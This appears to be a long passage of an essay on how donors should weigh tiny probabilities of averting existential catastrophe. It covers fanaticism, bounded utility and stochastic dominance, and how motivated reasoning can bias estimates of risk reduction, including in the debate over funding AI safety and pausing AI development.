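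Two more games use a blue coin. Blue saves 4, 8, 16 lives and so on, and Double Blue saves 8, 16, 32. The fanatic can take Blue, or take Double Blue and then, after seeing the result, exchange it for a ticket for Green. However many lives Double Blue saves, she will prefer Green. She can foresee this, so her choice is between Blue and Green, and Blue is better because its prizes are twice as large as Green's. She takes Blue and saves exactly half as many lives as she would have by keeping the result of Double Blue.

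A money pump is a series of choices that leaves someone certainly worse off than she needed to be. The fanatic could avoid this one by resolving to keep the result of Double Blue, but she would then have to follow her old plan even when she preferred something else. Tarsney thinks her best reply is that even a rational person cannot always avoid such losses when the possibilities are infinite. The money pump also requires prizes with no upper limit, so it does not show that anyone should refuse a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 10 billion people.

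### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Bounded utility is the most orthodox way to avoid fanaticism, but it violates Scale Independence and makes choices depend on ancient history. It also requires extreme caution near the upper bound and, if there is a lower bound, extreme risk-taking near it. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound especially hard to believe, since another year of suffering does not seem any less bad when there have already been many.

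Bounding utility may also fail to rule out long shots that reduce existential risk. Suppose that a future with N more lives has a utility of N/(N + 10^12), that humanity will have 10^16 more lives if it survives and none otherwise, and that the risk of extinction is one in a million. A safe bet adds 1,000 lives in either case. Those lives raise utility by about 10^-17 if humanity survives and by about 10^-9 if it dies out, so the expected gain is about 10^-15. Since survival is worth nearly 1, a long shot that reduces the risk of extinction by slightly more than 10^-15 beats the safe bet. If value were proportional to the number of lives, the reduction would have to exceed 10^-13. The bounded scale therefore favours the long shot more strongly, because a world that is already very good has little room for improvement.

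The other main approach is to ignore small probabilities, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended it. Smith argues that people cannot assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a practical rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability should also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would also need a margin of error, and so would each rule after it, until people could ignore everything.

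Ignoring every probability below a fixed cut-off has odd results. If the cut-off is one in a million, the rule ignores each ticket's chance of winning a lottery with 10 million tickets, but it would be absurd to ignore every possible winner. If two projects are alike except that one has an extra 1 in 10 million chance of killing a thousand people, the rule treats them as equally good. The rule also makes people change their minds predictably. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of being offered a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of saving a million. Beforehand, her overall chance of saving the million is 1 in 10,000, which she ignores, so she plans to save the one. If the offer comes, the chance is 1 in 100, so she takes the gamble. Petra Kosonen has shown that ignoring small probabilities can expose people to money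 pumps.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for treating some probabilities as zero, arguing that the evidence about very improbable outcomes often cannot support a definite number. This seems a sensible reason to distrust a claimed risk reduction of 10^-30. But it applies to any poorly supported estimate, large or small, and good statistics can support a very small probability.

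Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that those who reject fanaticism should not be too troubled by such difficulties. He thinks some of them defeat only the less plausible versions of the moderate view, and the others apply to fanaticism too. He compares theories of choice to classical mechanics, which works for objects of moderate size and speed but fails at the extremes. If he is right, a donor can keep multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives in ordinary cases without following the method to every extreme, though she still needs some idea of where it stops working.

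### Small changes in a moderate risk

The most careful way of ignoring small probabilities is to ignore the tails of a prospect, such as its best and worst 0.01% of outcomes. This avoids the trouble with lotteries, because the result doesn't depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. But Tarsney points out that it hardly affects existential-risk work. If a project lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99999%, neither extinction nor survival is a remote possibility. Ignoring the tails therefore excludes very little of either, and the tiny reduction in risk still gets full weight.

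A donor needs a stronger rule to discount d itself. She must always prefer a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake and whatever the initial probabilities. Tarsney calls this General Anti-Fanaticism and proves that it leads to cyclic preferences.

A table can show the idea of the proof. It lists four equally likely states of the world, and the numbers measure how good the outcome is in each. To keep the table small, suppose that a donor always prefers a sure gain of one unit to a 25% chance of gaining four.

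| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B can both be reached from 0, 4, 4, 4. Adding four units in state 1 gives A, while adding one unit in every state gives B, so she prefers B. For the same reason she prefers C to B, D to C, and A to D, so her preferences form a circle. The proof also works with a million states and a sure gain of 1,000 lives, provided that a better outcome is always possible. The circle then has about a million steps, which would make it hard to exploit, but Tarsney still considers it a very serious problem.

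He concludes that neither full fanaticism nor General Anti-Fanaticism is rational, but that people may adopt many attitudes in between. They may maximise a bounded utility function, or have no settled preference in some extreme choices. To avoid money pumps, they must not form any plan that, compared with an available alternative, gives them a worse chance of reaching some level of value and no better chance of reaching any other. According to an EA Forum summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks sceptics about fanaticism should prefer this view to anti-fanaticism.

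His position gives donors little guidance. It allows a utility function that is linear up to 10^52 lives or one that flattens after a thousand. If rationality were the only constraint, one donor could fund existential-risk work and another could buy bednets even if they agreed on every probability and on the value of every outcome.

### How small the probabilities are

Lewis's "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" suggests that a chance of one in a million is not small enough to raise doubts about giving it full weight. People routinely guard against such risks and consider it ordinary prudence. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, but pilots still practise and plan for them before take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the risk of an impact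 is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

The danger itself may be much more likely in the case of existential risk, but an individual donor changes that risk only slightly. Tarsney cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 1%. The table compares a cautious estimate that Tarsney builds from figures for biosecurity spending, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for work on artificial intelligence, and a more optimistic one by Benjamin Todd. The middle column uses $3,500 because saving a life through public health programmes costs roughly that much. All three estimates assume that the effect is proportional to the money.

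| Estimate | Risk reduction from $3,500 | Cost of a 1 in a million reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney, cautious | 1.4 × 10^-13 | $25 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 3.5 × 10^-11 | $100 million |
| Todd | 3.5 × 10^-10 | $10 million |

The comparison with aviation works for large foundations, but a typical donor's chance of making the difference is thousands or millions of times smaller than one in a million. Lewis himself thinks a chance of 10^-10 may be small enough to worry about. A career could have a larger effect than a typical donation. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point over their whole careers, each would have lowered it by an average of one in a million.

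But the probability also depends on how one groups actions together. By Lewis's rough estimate, failing to look before crossing a road once carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who crossed once a day for 80 years without looking would have about a 20% chance of being seriously injured. Under a rule that ignored risks below 1 in 100,000, she would have no reason to look at any single crossing, although looking is clearly worthwhile as a policy. Lewis therefore suggests that a project should not be dismissed for its small probability if, on some reasonable grouping, it changes the probability of the outcome by at least one in a million. A $3,500 donation would then qualify if it were part of a $100 million programme that met this threshold.

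### Extinction happens only once

Monton objects that the usual long-run defence of expected value fails for people who live once and make few decisions. Extinction makes the objection more pressing, since humanity could not recover from losing that gamble even once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, even very unlikely successes will occur somewhere, so maximising is a good policy for the group.

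This reply is strongest when the projects are independent. Suppose that 8 billion people each take 10,000 independent gambles, each with a 1 in 10^15 chance of success. The chance that at least one gamble succeeds is about 8%. If the odds were 1 in 10^12, about 80 would succeed. Contributions to existential safety don't average out like this, because they all bear on a single outcome, whether humanity survives, however many people donate.

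A better answer for such cases is to consider the donors together. If a million donors lower the risk from 10% to 5%, their joint project has a 5% chance of making the difference, which is not a tiny probability. Monton could still say that each donor should consider only what her own money does. But if they all reasoned that way, they would give up a large reduction in the risk because each donor's share of it was too small.

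### When other theories agree with expected value

Tarsney's more surprising argument for funding such long shots relies only on stochastic dominance. This is the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Bounded utility and most other rivals to expected value satisfy this principle.

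Normally a long shot does not dominate a safe bet that saves s lives, because only the safe bet is certain to do some good. But if the aim is to make the world as good as possible, the outcome also depends on many things that the donor cannot affect, such as the lives of past animals and distant aliens. Call her uncertainty about those things R, measured as the gap in lives between the 25th and 75th percentiles of her estimate. Now choose any target for the total value of the world. The safe bet makes the difference only if everything else falls short of the target by less than s, which has a probability of at most about s/R. The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and everything else falls short by less than its huge prize. If its probability p is greater than about

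s/R,

and the donor gives enough probability to extreme totals, it can offer the better chance of reaching every target. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* describes the gamble as better across the board than the supposed guarantee.

The safe bet in the table above saves one life for $3,500. If R is 10^14 lives, the long shot needs a p of about 10^-14 to match it. Tarsney allows that humanity may have only a 1 in 100 chance of achieving most of its potential after surviving this century, which lowers his cautious estimate to 1.4 × 10^-15, below the threshold, and Todd's to 3.5 × 10^-12, above it. Tarsney thinks the long shot probably has the higher expected value, since even a small credence in the optimistic estimate is enough. But an R as high as 10^14 depends on counting animals. If R were 10 billion lives, the threshold would be 10^-10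 and even Todd's estimate would fall short.

Because p and s both grow with the size of the donation, this test does not penalise small donors as a fixed cut-off does. Once p is below the threshold, a larger prize makes no difference, which also protects people from Pascal's mugger. The same limit matters in everyday life. There is a tiny chance that you are carrying an unknown disease that could kill everyone. If enough future lives are at stake, expected-value reasoning could require you to wear protective equipment to work and never eat in a restaurant. Tarsney thinks the chance of making a difference is probably too small, compared with what you would give up, for stochastic dominance to require this.

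The argument depends on the donor caring about the total value of the world. A donor who cares only about the difference she makes can leave out past animals and aliens, and the long shot then no longer dominates. But she would have to explain why it matters that the improvement comes from her.

### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

Richard Pettigrew showed that risk aversion can make a person worry less about extinction rather than more, because some futures may be worse than extinction. His argument uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes.

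To see how this works, suppose that if humanity survives there is a 20% chance of a very good future worth 1, a 10% chance of an equally bad one worth −1, and a 70% chance of a future worth 0. Extinction is also worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.1, so reducing the risk of extinction is good. On one version of Buchak's theory, we start with the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that far. Certain survival is then worth

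−1 + 0.9² + 0.2² = −0.15.

If there is a 1% chance of extinction instead, the bad future has a probability of 9.9% and the good one 19.8%. The result is

−1 + 0.901² + 0.198² ≈ −0.149.

The risk of extinction makes the prospect slightly better for a risk-averse donor, so she would have a reason to hasten extinction even though she thought survival had positive expected value. This argument works only if terrible futures are a real possibility, because Buchak's theory would always favour survival if no future could be worse than extinction. Background uncertainty might also make the donor's choices match those of expected-value reasoning, but it would have to be large compared with the futures at stake, which may contain 10^16 lives or more.

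Beckstead and Thomas describe another problem for a donor who isn't sure which theory of value is right. If she gives any credence to a reckless theory and handles her uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories, she will become reckless herself. She can avoid this by handling that uncertainty differently, but then she needs a reason to use expected utility for uncertainty about the world and not about value.

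### Choosing between two long shots

This dispute matters most when a donor compares a long shot with a safe bet, and much less when she chooses between the asteroid survey and the pandemic laboratory. The laboratory reduces the risk three times as much and the two are otherwise alike, so it stochastically dominates the survey. A fanatic, a person with bounded utility and a follower of Tarsney's permissive view should all choose the laboratory if they think survival is good. Someone who rounds both risk reductions down to zero has no reason to prefer either, unless she uses the ignored probabilities to break the tie.

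The theories can disagree when the payoffs differ. Suppose one project has a 3 × 10^-8 chance of securing 10^16 lives, and another has a 1 × 10^-8 chance of securing 10^20. The second has over 3,000 times as many expected lives and is also better on the square-root scale. On the bounded scale N/(N + 10^12), where N is the number of lives, both futures are nearly as good as possible, so the first project is about three times better. A donor choosing between preventing extinction and helping humanity settle other galaxies may therefore need to decide how she feels about risk, even though both projects are very unlikely to succeed.

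## How the argument can be fitted to a conclusion already held

A donor who has decided how much weight to give tiny probabilities still has to estimate the probability in question. The payoff V is enormous and nobody can measure the probability d, so whoever estimates d largely determines the conclusion. A project's supporter can choose a d that favors it without lying or even noticing, because estimates of d usually come from multiplying several uncertain figures.

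Suppose a research programme hopes to make a dangerous new technology safe. Its d is the product of five factors, and for each one reasonable people could defend figures a hundredfold apart:

| Factor | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives this century | 0.5% | 50% |
| It causes an existential catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent one | 0.2% | 20% |
| More research could prevent that catastrophe | 0.5% | 50% |
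| This programme supplies the research that makes the difference | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The people building the technology use the results | 0.4% | 40% |
| Risk reduction (d) | 2 × 10^-16 | 2 × 10^-6 |

The highest product is 100^5, or 10^10, times the lowest. With V at 10^16, the programme saves 2 lives in expectation on the lowest figures and 20 billion on the highest. A safe bet that saves 1,000 lives and has no effect on the risk is 500 times better than the programme on the lowest figures, but 20 million times worse on the highest. Someone who began with the lowest figures could make the programme win by multiplying each of the five by 3.5, and none of the new figures would look strange.

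Unbiased estimates of d would vary less than the table suggests, because high guesses for some factors usually offset low guesses for others. If someone picked each factor at random from its range, evenly across the powers of ten, d would come within a factor of 100 of the maximum only once in 120 tries, and about 95% of the results would lie within a range of 10^5. But someone who wants the programme to win can choose a favourable value for each of the five factors. This bias further inflates the highest estimates, which the optimizer's curse inflates even when nobody is biased.

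Whoever makes the estimate also chooses how many steps to include. A critic can split a step with a 50% chance into five smaller steps, give each of them 50%, and bring the chance down to about 3%, although the later steps may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. A supporter can leave out a step, such as whether the researchers will finish in time, which amounts to giving it a probability of 1.

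### Leaving out the alternatives

Even someone who estimates the inputs honestly can get the answer she wants by choosing what to compare. Suppose an opera lover argues that opera tours improve relations between hostile countries and so lower existential risk by 10^-12. With V at 10^16, a tour is worth 10,000 lives. That makes it much better than doing nothing, but any action with a positive d is better than doing nothing if it does no other harm.

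Even if she considers a rival, she may count the opera's effect on the risk but set the rival's to zero. The same money would buy bednets that save 1,000 lives, so the opera, at 10,000 expected lives, seems ten times better. But if the bednets also reduce the risk by 10^-12, their expected value is 11,000 lives, which is more than the opera's. The comparison depends on the difference between the two risk reductions, and she has estimated only one of them.

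The argument can therefore be fitted to a conclusion in three ways: by choosing the inputs, by comparing the favoured action only with doing nothing, and by ignoring how rival actions affect the risk. Each needs a different remedy. For example, more careful research on the opera's d would not supply the missing figure for the bednets.

### Experiments on convenient uncertainty

Psychologists have studied how people use ambiguity to justify what they already want. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguished factors that a decision-maker thinks she should consider from factors that she wants to consider but knows she should not. For example, a manager who wants to hire a friend will find it hard to justify the choice if the friend scored 78 on a test and a stranger scored 82. If she knows only that both scored between 70 and 90, she can easily persuade herself that the friend did better.

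Hsee tested this idea in two studies with different settings. The factor that people knew they should ignore influenced their judgments more when the legitimate factors were ambiguous than when they were clear. The results also suggested that people were justifying their judgments to themselves, so a donor may be just as prone to this bias when doing the calculation in private.

A 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, described in *A Model of Justification* (2020), shows a similar pattern in behaviour. People were asked to choose between two rooms with film projectors, and a person in a wheelchair was sitting in one of the rooms. They typically chose the empty room when the two films were different, but not when they were the same. A preference for one film apparently gave them an acceptable reason to avoid the stranger.

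*A Model of Justification* also discusses experiments in which participants acted as investment advisers and one option came with a larger bribe. They seem to have felt able to choose that option only if they could convince themselves it was better. The paper explains this by supposing that an adviser can adopt whichever attitude to risk favours the option with the larger bribe, so long as she could hold that attitude without a bribe. Tarsney's view that rationality permits many attitudes to risk would give such an adviser many to choose from.

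In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) had people in a laboratory evaluate risky payoffs for themselves and for a charity. They responded to both kinds of risk in much the same way unless they had to trade their own money against the charity's. In that case, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payoffs and less averse to it in their own, and so chose the money for themselves more often. Exley concluded that people use risk as an excuse not to give. The result suggests that biased reasoning about risk is not limited to supporters of long shots, since the participants used uncertainty to avoid helping.

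People can distort evidence even without a selfish motive. Once one option takes the lead during a decision, people tend to judge new information in its favour. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 515 participants that found a similar amount of distortion in five kinds of hypothetical risky choice, including gambles for money and choices about frequent-flyer miles. Small distortions add up. If a donor reads ten neutral reports but takes each as favouring the pandemic laboratory by odds of 1.2 to 1, she will end up believing that the evidence favours it by about 6 to 1.

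No participant in these experiments estimated an existential risk, so the results cannot show how large the bias is in such estimates. But d is far more ambiguous than the quality of a film, and a donor rarely sees a result that would show her estimate was wrong.

### Surprising and suspicious convergence

Lewis calls a common sign of fitted reasoning "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, and Oliver then says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

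It would be surprising if the charity that is best for the arts were also best for human welfare, even if the two goals usually went together. Suppose 1,000 charities have scores for each goal that follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The best charity for the arts then has only about a 4% chance of also being the best for human welfare. Many other charities are nearly as good for the arts, and one of them will probably do better on everything else that matters for welfare. Working to excel at one goal can also make a charity worse at the other, as when an athlete trains for throwing rather than running.

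Coincidences of this kind are less surprising when there are few options, when the two goals are very closely related, or when a few options are enormously better than the rest, which may well be true of charities. It is also much easier to believe that an action is good for two purposes than that it is the best for both.

How much Eleanor should learn from Oliver's claim depends on how readily people like him make it. Suppose that every opera lover would say the opera was best for welfare if it were, and half of them would say so even if it were not. Hearing the claim then raises the probability that it is true from 4% to about 8%. If only one opera lover in 100 would say so if it were not, the probability rises to about 80%. Eleanor could look for bias by comparing people who loved the opera before they thought about human welfare with people who came to the opera later. If the first group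 reaches Oliver's conclusion much more often, at least one group is probably biased.

Lewis applied this to effective altruists who accept that the far future matters most and then conclude that their old cause, such as global poverty or animal welfare, is still the best one. They typically say that trying to improve the far future directly is speculative, while their own charity has clear benefits now and good effects later, but those later effects are speculative too. If an animal charity's main value lies in the far future, the animal charities that are best for the future would probably differ from those that are best for animals alive today, yet the recommendations are usually the same.

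A person can honestly conclude that the argument supports a cause they already favoured. For example, someone who fears that a spacefaring civilisation will treat animals cruelly may reach an animal charity by a short and direct argument. Lewis admitted that he had made suspicious arguments for global poverty himself, and that he had probably not decided to stay in medicine on the merits. He could not think of good examples among supporters of far-future causes. He attributed this either to his own bias or to a selection effect, because he thought those supporters would make the same mistake more often if their causes were less esoteric.

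### Computer scientists and computer science

The journalist Dylan Matthews gave an example in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), his Vox article about a conference of effective altruists he attended that summer at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. He charged that people trained in computer science had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply by several members of the movement, quotes his complaint that effective altruism was once mostly about global poverty but was increasingly about funding such research to prevent an AI apocalypse.

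This looks like the case of Oliver and the opera, because these people concluded that the work they enjoyed and were trained to do was also the most important work in the world. But some of them may have taken up computer science because they were already worried about AI, and people who understand a technology may be the first to see its dangers. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what they believed before they chose their careers, and we can't learn that from a weekend at a conference.

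Matthews's second charge, which does not depend on anyone's motives, was that the probabilities in the stakes argument were made up. With V at 10^52, a $1,000 donation to an AI safety organisation would save 10^35 lives in expectation if it reduced the risk by 10^-17, but practically nobody if it reduced the risk by 10^-66. He did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which figure was right.

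Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that a donation's chance of making a difference is probably not 10^-66, the figure Matthews had offered. To show how small that number is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10^-65, ten times Matthews's figure.

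Alexander exaggerated when he wrote that nothing is ever 10^-66, since any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10^-68. He was right that Matthews had no reason to use such a low probability for a research grant. But d can be low without a chain of absurd coincidences, because a grant may be almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one.

His reply also works better for some values of V than for others. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 10^-11, while the same sum spent on bednets saves 0.25 lives. If V is 10^52, a critic has to cut the estimated d by a factor of 4 × 10^41 before bednets have the higher expected value, which does amount to adding zeroes. If V is 10^16, the factor is only 400,000, which is large but well within the 10^10 range that five uncertain factors can produce.

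Alexander then pointed out that astronomers can predict the yearly chance of a giant asteroid impact quite well, and that the stakes argument applies to asteroids too. A critic who dismisses AI risk by assigning it an extremely small probability still has to answer that case. But she would need to know how much a donation lowers the chance of an impact, and she can't work that out from the chance of the impact alone.

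Another reply, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, praises much of his earlier writing on effective altruism but argues that factual mistakes and gaps in his research undermine major parts of his criticism. Even if that is right, it does not settle how to choose d.

### One premise about AI, two opposite conclusions

The AI debate also shows how one premise can support opposite actions. In March 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which argued that advanced AI might be extremely dangerous and that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models. The company took this as a reason to build such models itself. In the same month an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, cited the danger of losing control of civilisation as a reason to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In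 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called for a worldwide halt.

A simple calculation shows how both sides can accept the same V and agree that the danger is real. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 8% if a careful company joins the leading developers. If it stays out and a careless company takes its place, the risk is 12%. If it stays out and nobody takes its place, development slows and the risk is 5%. Let q be the probability that a careless company steps in. The risk without the careful company is then

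0.12q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.07q.

Joining lowers the risk if q is above 3/7, or about 43%, and raises it if q is lower. A founder who puts q at 90% concludes that joining lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points. A critic who puts it at 20% concludes that joining raises the risk by 1.6 points. With V at 10^16, the founder thinks the company will save 3.3 × 10^14 lives in expectation, and the critic thinks it will lose 1.6 × 10^14. A larger V would raise both figures but would not be evidence about q.

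Both sides can also leave out alternatives. The founder may compare the company only with a careless rival and forget that the same people could campaign for limits on everyone. The critic may compare a pause only with an unrestrained race and ignore the chance that a pause would move research to less careful places. Employees of the company may own shares in it, and the critic may have built a reputation on earlier warnings. These interests are reasons to check both estimates of q, but evidence about how quickly competitors have filled gaps in the past would help much more in judging which estimate is closer to the truth.

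Magnus Vinding argues in *Thoughts on AI pause* that the debate often starts from a misleading choice between a bad outcome, losing control to AI, and a good one, keeping humans in control. Humans in control might also cause suffering on a vast scale, so someone who wants to prevent it has to compare how likely it is in each case. On this view, two people could agree about q and every probability in the calculation and still not know whether joining the race makes the future better.

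### Why misuse does not refute the argument

Matthews objected that the stakes argument could defend "just about anything". The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) approvingly quotes his example of a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. If enough lives are at stake, even a minute chance that the wizard is telling the truth seems to make the payment worthwhile.

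But this compares paying the wizard only with keeping the money or spending it on something that doesn't affect extinction. The same $10 could go to an asteroid survey, and the wizard has given no reason to think his spell is more likely to save humanity. The argument can justify any action only for someone who accepts any value of d and ignores the alternatives. Someone who makes either mistake has misapplied the argument, but its premises may all still be true.

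Rejecting a conclusion because of where it came from is also a mistake. Oliver may be biased and still be right about the opera. Eleanor can reasonably give less weight to his testimony, since he has probably selected the evidence, but if he produces figures, she has to check them. A biased person may know facts that nobody else has bothered to collect. She may also be wrong about his bias, and he can easily accuse her of being biased too.

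Critics also have to supply an estimate. If V is 10^16, a donor who chooses to save 1,000 lives with bednets rather than fund the research programme is acting as if the programme lowers the risk by less than 10^-13 more than the bednets do. Unless she rejects another part of the argument, for example because she assumes a smaller V or is unwilling to gamble, her choice depends on a value of d as uncertain as the supporter's, and she may not have written it down. If an estimate is explicit, an opponent can at least say which of the five factors is too high.

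Bentham's Bulldog complains in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* that people use the comparison with Pascal to avoid conclusions that would require them to change their lives. When the blogger argued that insects might suffer intensely, many readers called it a Pascal's mugging, although the argument used a 10% chance that insects feel intense pain. There are about 10^18 insects, or over 100 million for every human. If all of them were suffering at once, a 10% chance would mean more than 12 million insects in pain per human in expectation. One can dispute how intense their pain is, but 10% is far higher than the odds Pascal gave his mugger.

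The blogger adds that nobody would play Russian roulette just because the gun had more than ten chambers. In the blogger's experience, nobody calls it a Pascalian wager to say that the war in Ukraine is bad partly because it might lead to nuclear war. People who already oppose the war can accept that point without giving anything up. The blogger suggests that anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's mugging should reconsider.

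Exley's experiment gives this complaint some support, since participants became warier of the charity's risks when its gain would cost them money. But some people who make the comparison with Pascal are thinking of a donor's tiny chance of changing the outcome, or the chance that the future contains 10^52 lives. They can take a 10% risk of extinction from AI seriously and still doubt a calculation that relies on those figures.

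A commenter on the blog post finds expected-value reasoning sound but admits to ignoring it when the results are too strange, and suspects that its defenders do the same without admitting it. The commenter argues that if there is even a slim chance that everyone goes to heaven, the calculation would favour painlessly ending the human race. Most people who defend long shots reject that conclusion. They could reply that people who survive can still reach heaven later, or that some other act gives more people a better chance of it, but they have to argue this as carefully as they expect their critics to argue.

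Alexander sees a willingness to accept strange results as one of the founding ideas of effective altruism. Calculations have led people to give to deworming programmes rather than to a beggar they pass on the way to work, or to worry more about chickens than about people. If they could add zeroes whenever they disliked an answer, they would never have changed their minds. These cases are good evidence that calculation can change people's minds, but they do not show that every strange conclusion came about that way. The idea that funding computer science research could save the world is strange, but it is also convenient for computer scientists. Alexander himself gave less than a third of his donations to existential-risk charities, a limit he could not justify and called an exception that preserved his sanity.

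### What the safeguards catch

A donor can make it harder to fit the figures to a conclusion by stating d and its range before working out which project the figures favour. If she writes down that the research programme's d lies between 10^-15 and 10^-13, she cannot quietly move it to 10^-9 after a friend offers her a job there. It also helps if five people each estimate one factor without seeing the others' figures, because their estimates are then less likely to lean the same way. But a donor who has followed the debate for years already knows which values support her side. And if her honest range spans a factor of 10^10, almost any value she later chooses will fall inside it.

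Running the same calculation for rival actions exposes the opera lover, who gave the bednets a d of zero, and anyone who has considered only doing nothing as the alternative. But the comparison is fair only if the donor looks equally hard for the rivals' effects, and she will probably know far more about the project she likes. She also chooses the rivals, so a supporter of the pandemic laboratory can always compare it with a worse one.

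The results may be too imprecise to rank the projects. If two estimates each span a range of 10^10 and share no factors, their ratio can span 10^20. Projects that address the same danger are easier to compare because some factors cancel. Two programmes for making the same technology safe share the first two factors in the table, which reduces the range of the ratio to 10^12. That range is still enormous, but the donor can compare the programmes without settling when the technology will arrive.

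Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect a bias in favour of the status quo. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would also be bad, should explain why the present amount is best. For example, a person who opposes slowing AI development by a year can ask herself whether speeding it up by a year would be good. If not, she needs a reason to think that the current speed, which nobody chose for its safety, is about right.

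There may be a good reason to prefer the present pace, since slowing down might cost a careful company its lead, while speeding up would leave less time for safety research. The test detects an unexamined attachment to the present pace, but anyone who favours faster or slower development passes it easily, whether or not the evidence supports them. It doesn't help with the founder and the critic, who both want to change something and disagree about q. A more useful reversal for them would be for each to ask whether an equally good argument for the other side would have persuaded them.

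Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes when its inputs change. Alexander gives an example from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers. It estimates that an average doctor gives her patients a total of about 4 years of healthy life for each year she works. If she earned $150,000 that year and gave a tenth of it to effective charities, the donation would provide about 300 years. By these figures, donating does about 75 times as much good as treating patients, so it would still do more good even if the estimate for treating patients were 50 times too low. This makes it hard to argue that the result depends on inputs chosen to produce it.

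The same analysis can make the result look more robust than it is if it changes only one input at a time. Suppose a donor starts from the middle of each range in the table, a tenth of the highest figure. The programme's d is then 2 × 10^-11, which is 200 times the threshold for beating the safe bet when V is 10^16. Lowering a factor to the bottom of its range divides d by 10, so the programme still wins with one or two factors at the bottom. With three at the bottom, d is 2 × 10^-14 and the safe bet wins. The donor therefore has to vary the factors together, especially if the same optimism may have raised all of them.

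Sensitivity analysis also depends on the model including the right steps and options. Carl Shulman noted in the comments on *Stop Adding Zeroes* that the calculation about doctors applies to a typical doctor in a rich country. A doctor who worked on drugs for neglected diseases or fought malaria could do much more good, and changing the typical doctor's figures would not reveal that option. Similarly, all the factors in the table are positive, so no combination of them can show that the programme raises the risk. A donor would have to add the possible harm as a separate term, and if she is clueless about its size, the analysis can only show that the answer depends on it.

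Karnofsky's answer to fragile calculations is cluster thinking. A person looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, the record of similar projects and the opinion of experts, and limits the influence of each according to its reliability. In sequence thinking, by contrast, she builds one model of the decision, multiplies its factors and accepts the result. Cluster thinking limits the calculation's influence, so including 10^52 lives in it isn't enough to settle the matter.

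Weighing several perspectives exposes a conclusion that rests on one extreme number, but it may also lead a donor to miss a real opportunity if one speculative argument is right and everything else is uninformative. A group of like-minded people can also mistake a single perspective for several. The computer scientists at the 2015 conference might have consulted a calculation, their friends and the experts they admired, and found much the same view in all three. Somebody still has to decide how reliable each perspective is, and has no more chance of measuring this than of measuring d.

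In 2016 Karnofsky, then head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described worldview diversification, which means dividing money between broad sets of values and beliefs that a donor finds plausible. She might give 50% of her budget to existential risk, 30% to global health and 20% to animals, and keep to that division even if one calculation suggests that existential risk is a trillion times more important. She then loses at most half her budget if the calculation is a product of wishful thinking, but gives up half of the expected benefit if it is right, assuming that each dollar spent on existential risk does equal good.

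Dividing the budget keeps her from relying entirely on one argument fitted to a conclusion she already holds, but she can fit the percentages to that conclusion too. The division also does little about the choice of projects within each share. The half set aside for existential risk has to go to the asteroid survey, the pandemic laboratory or something else, and the supporters of each will offer their own estimates of d.
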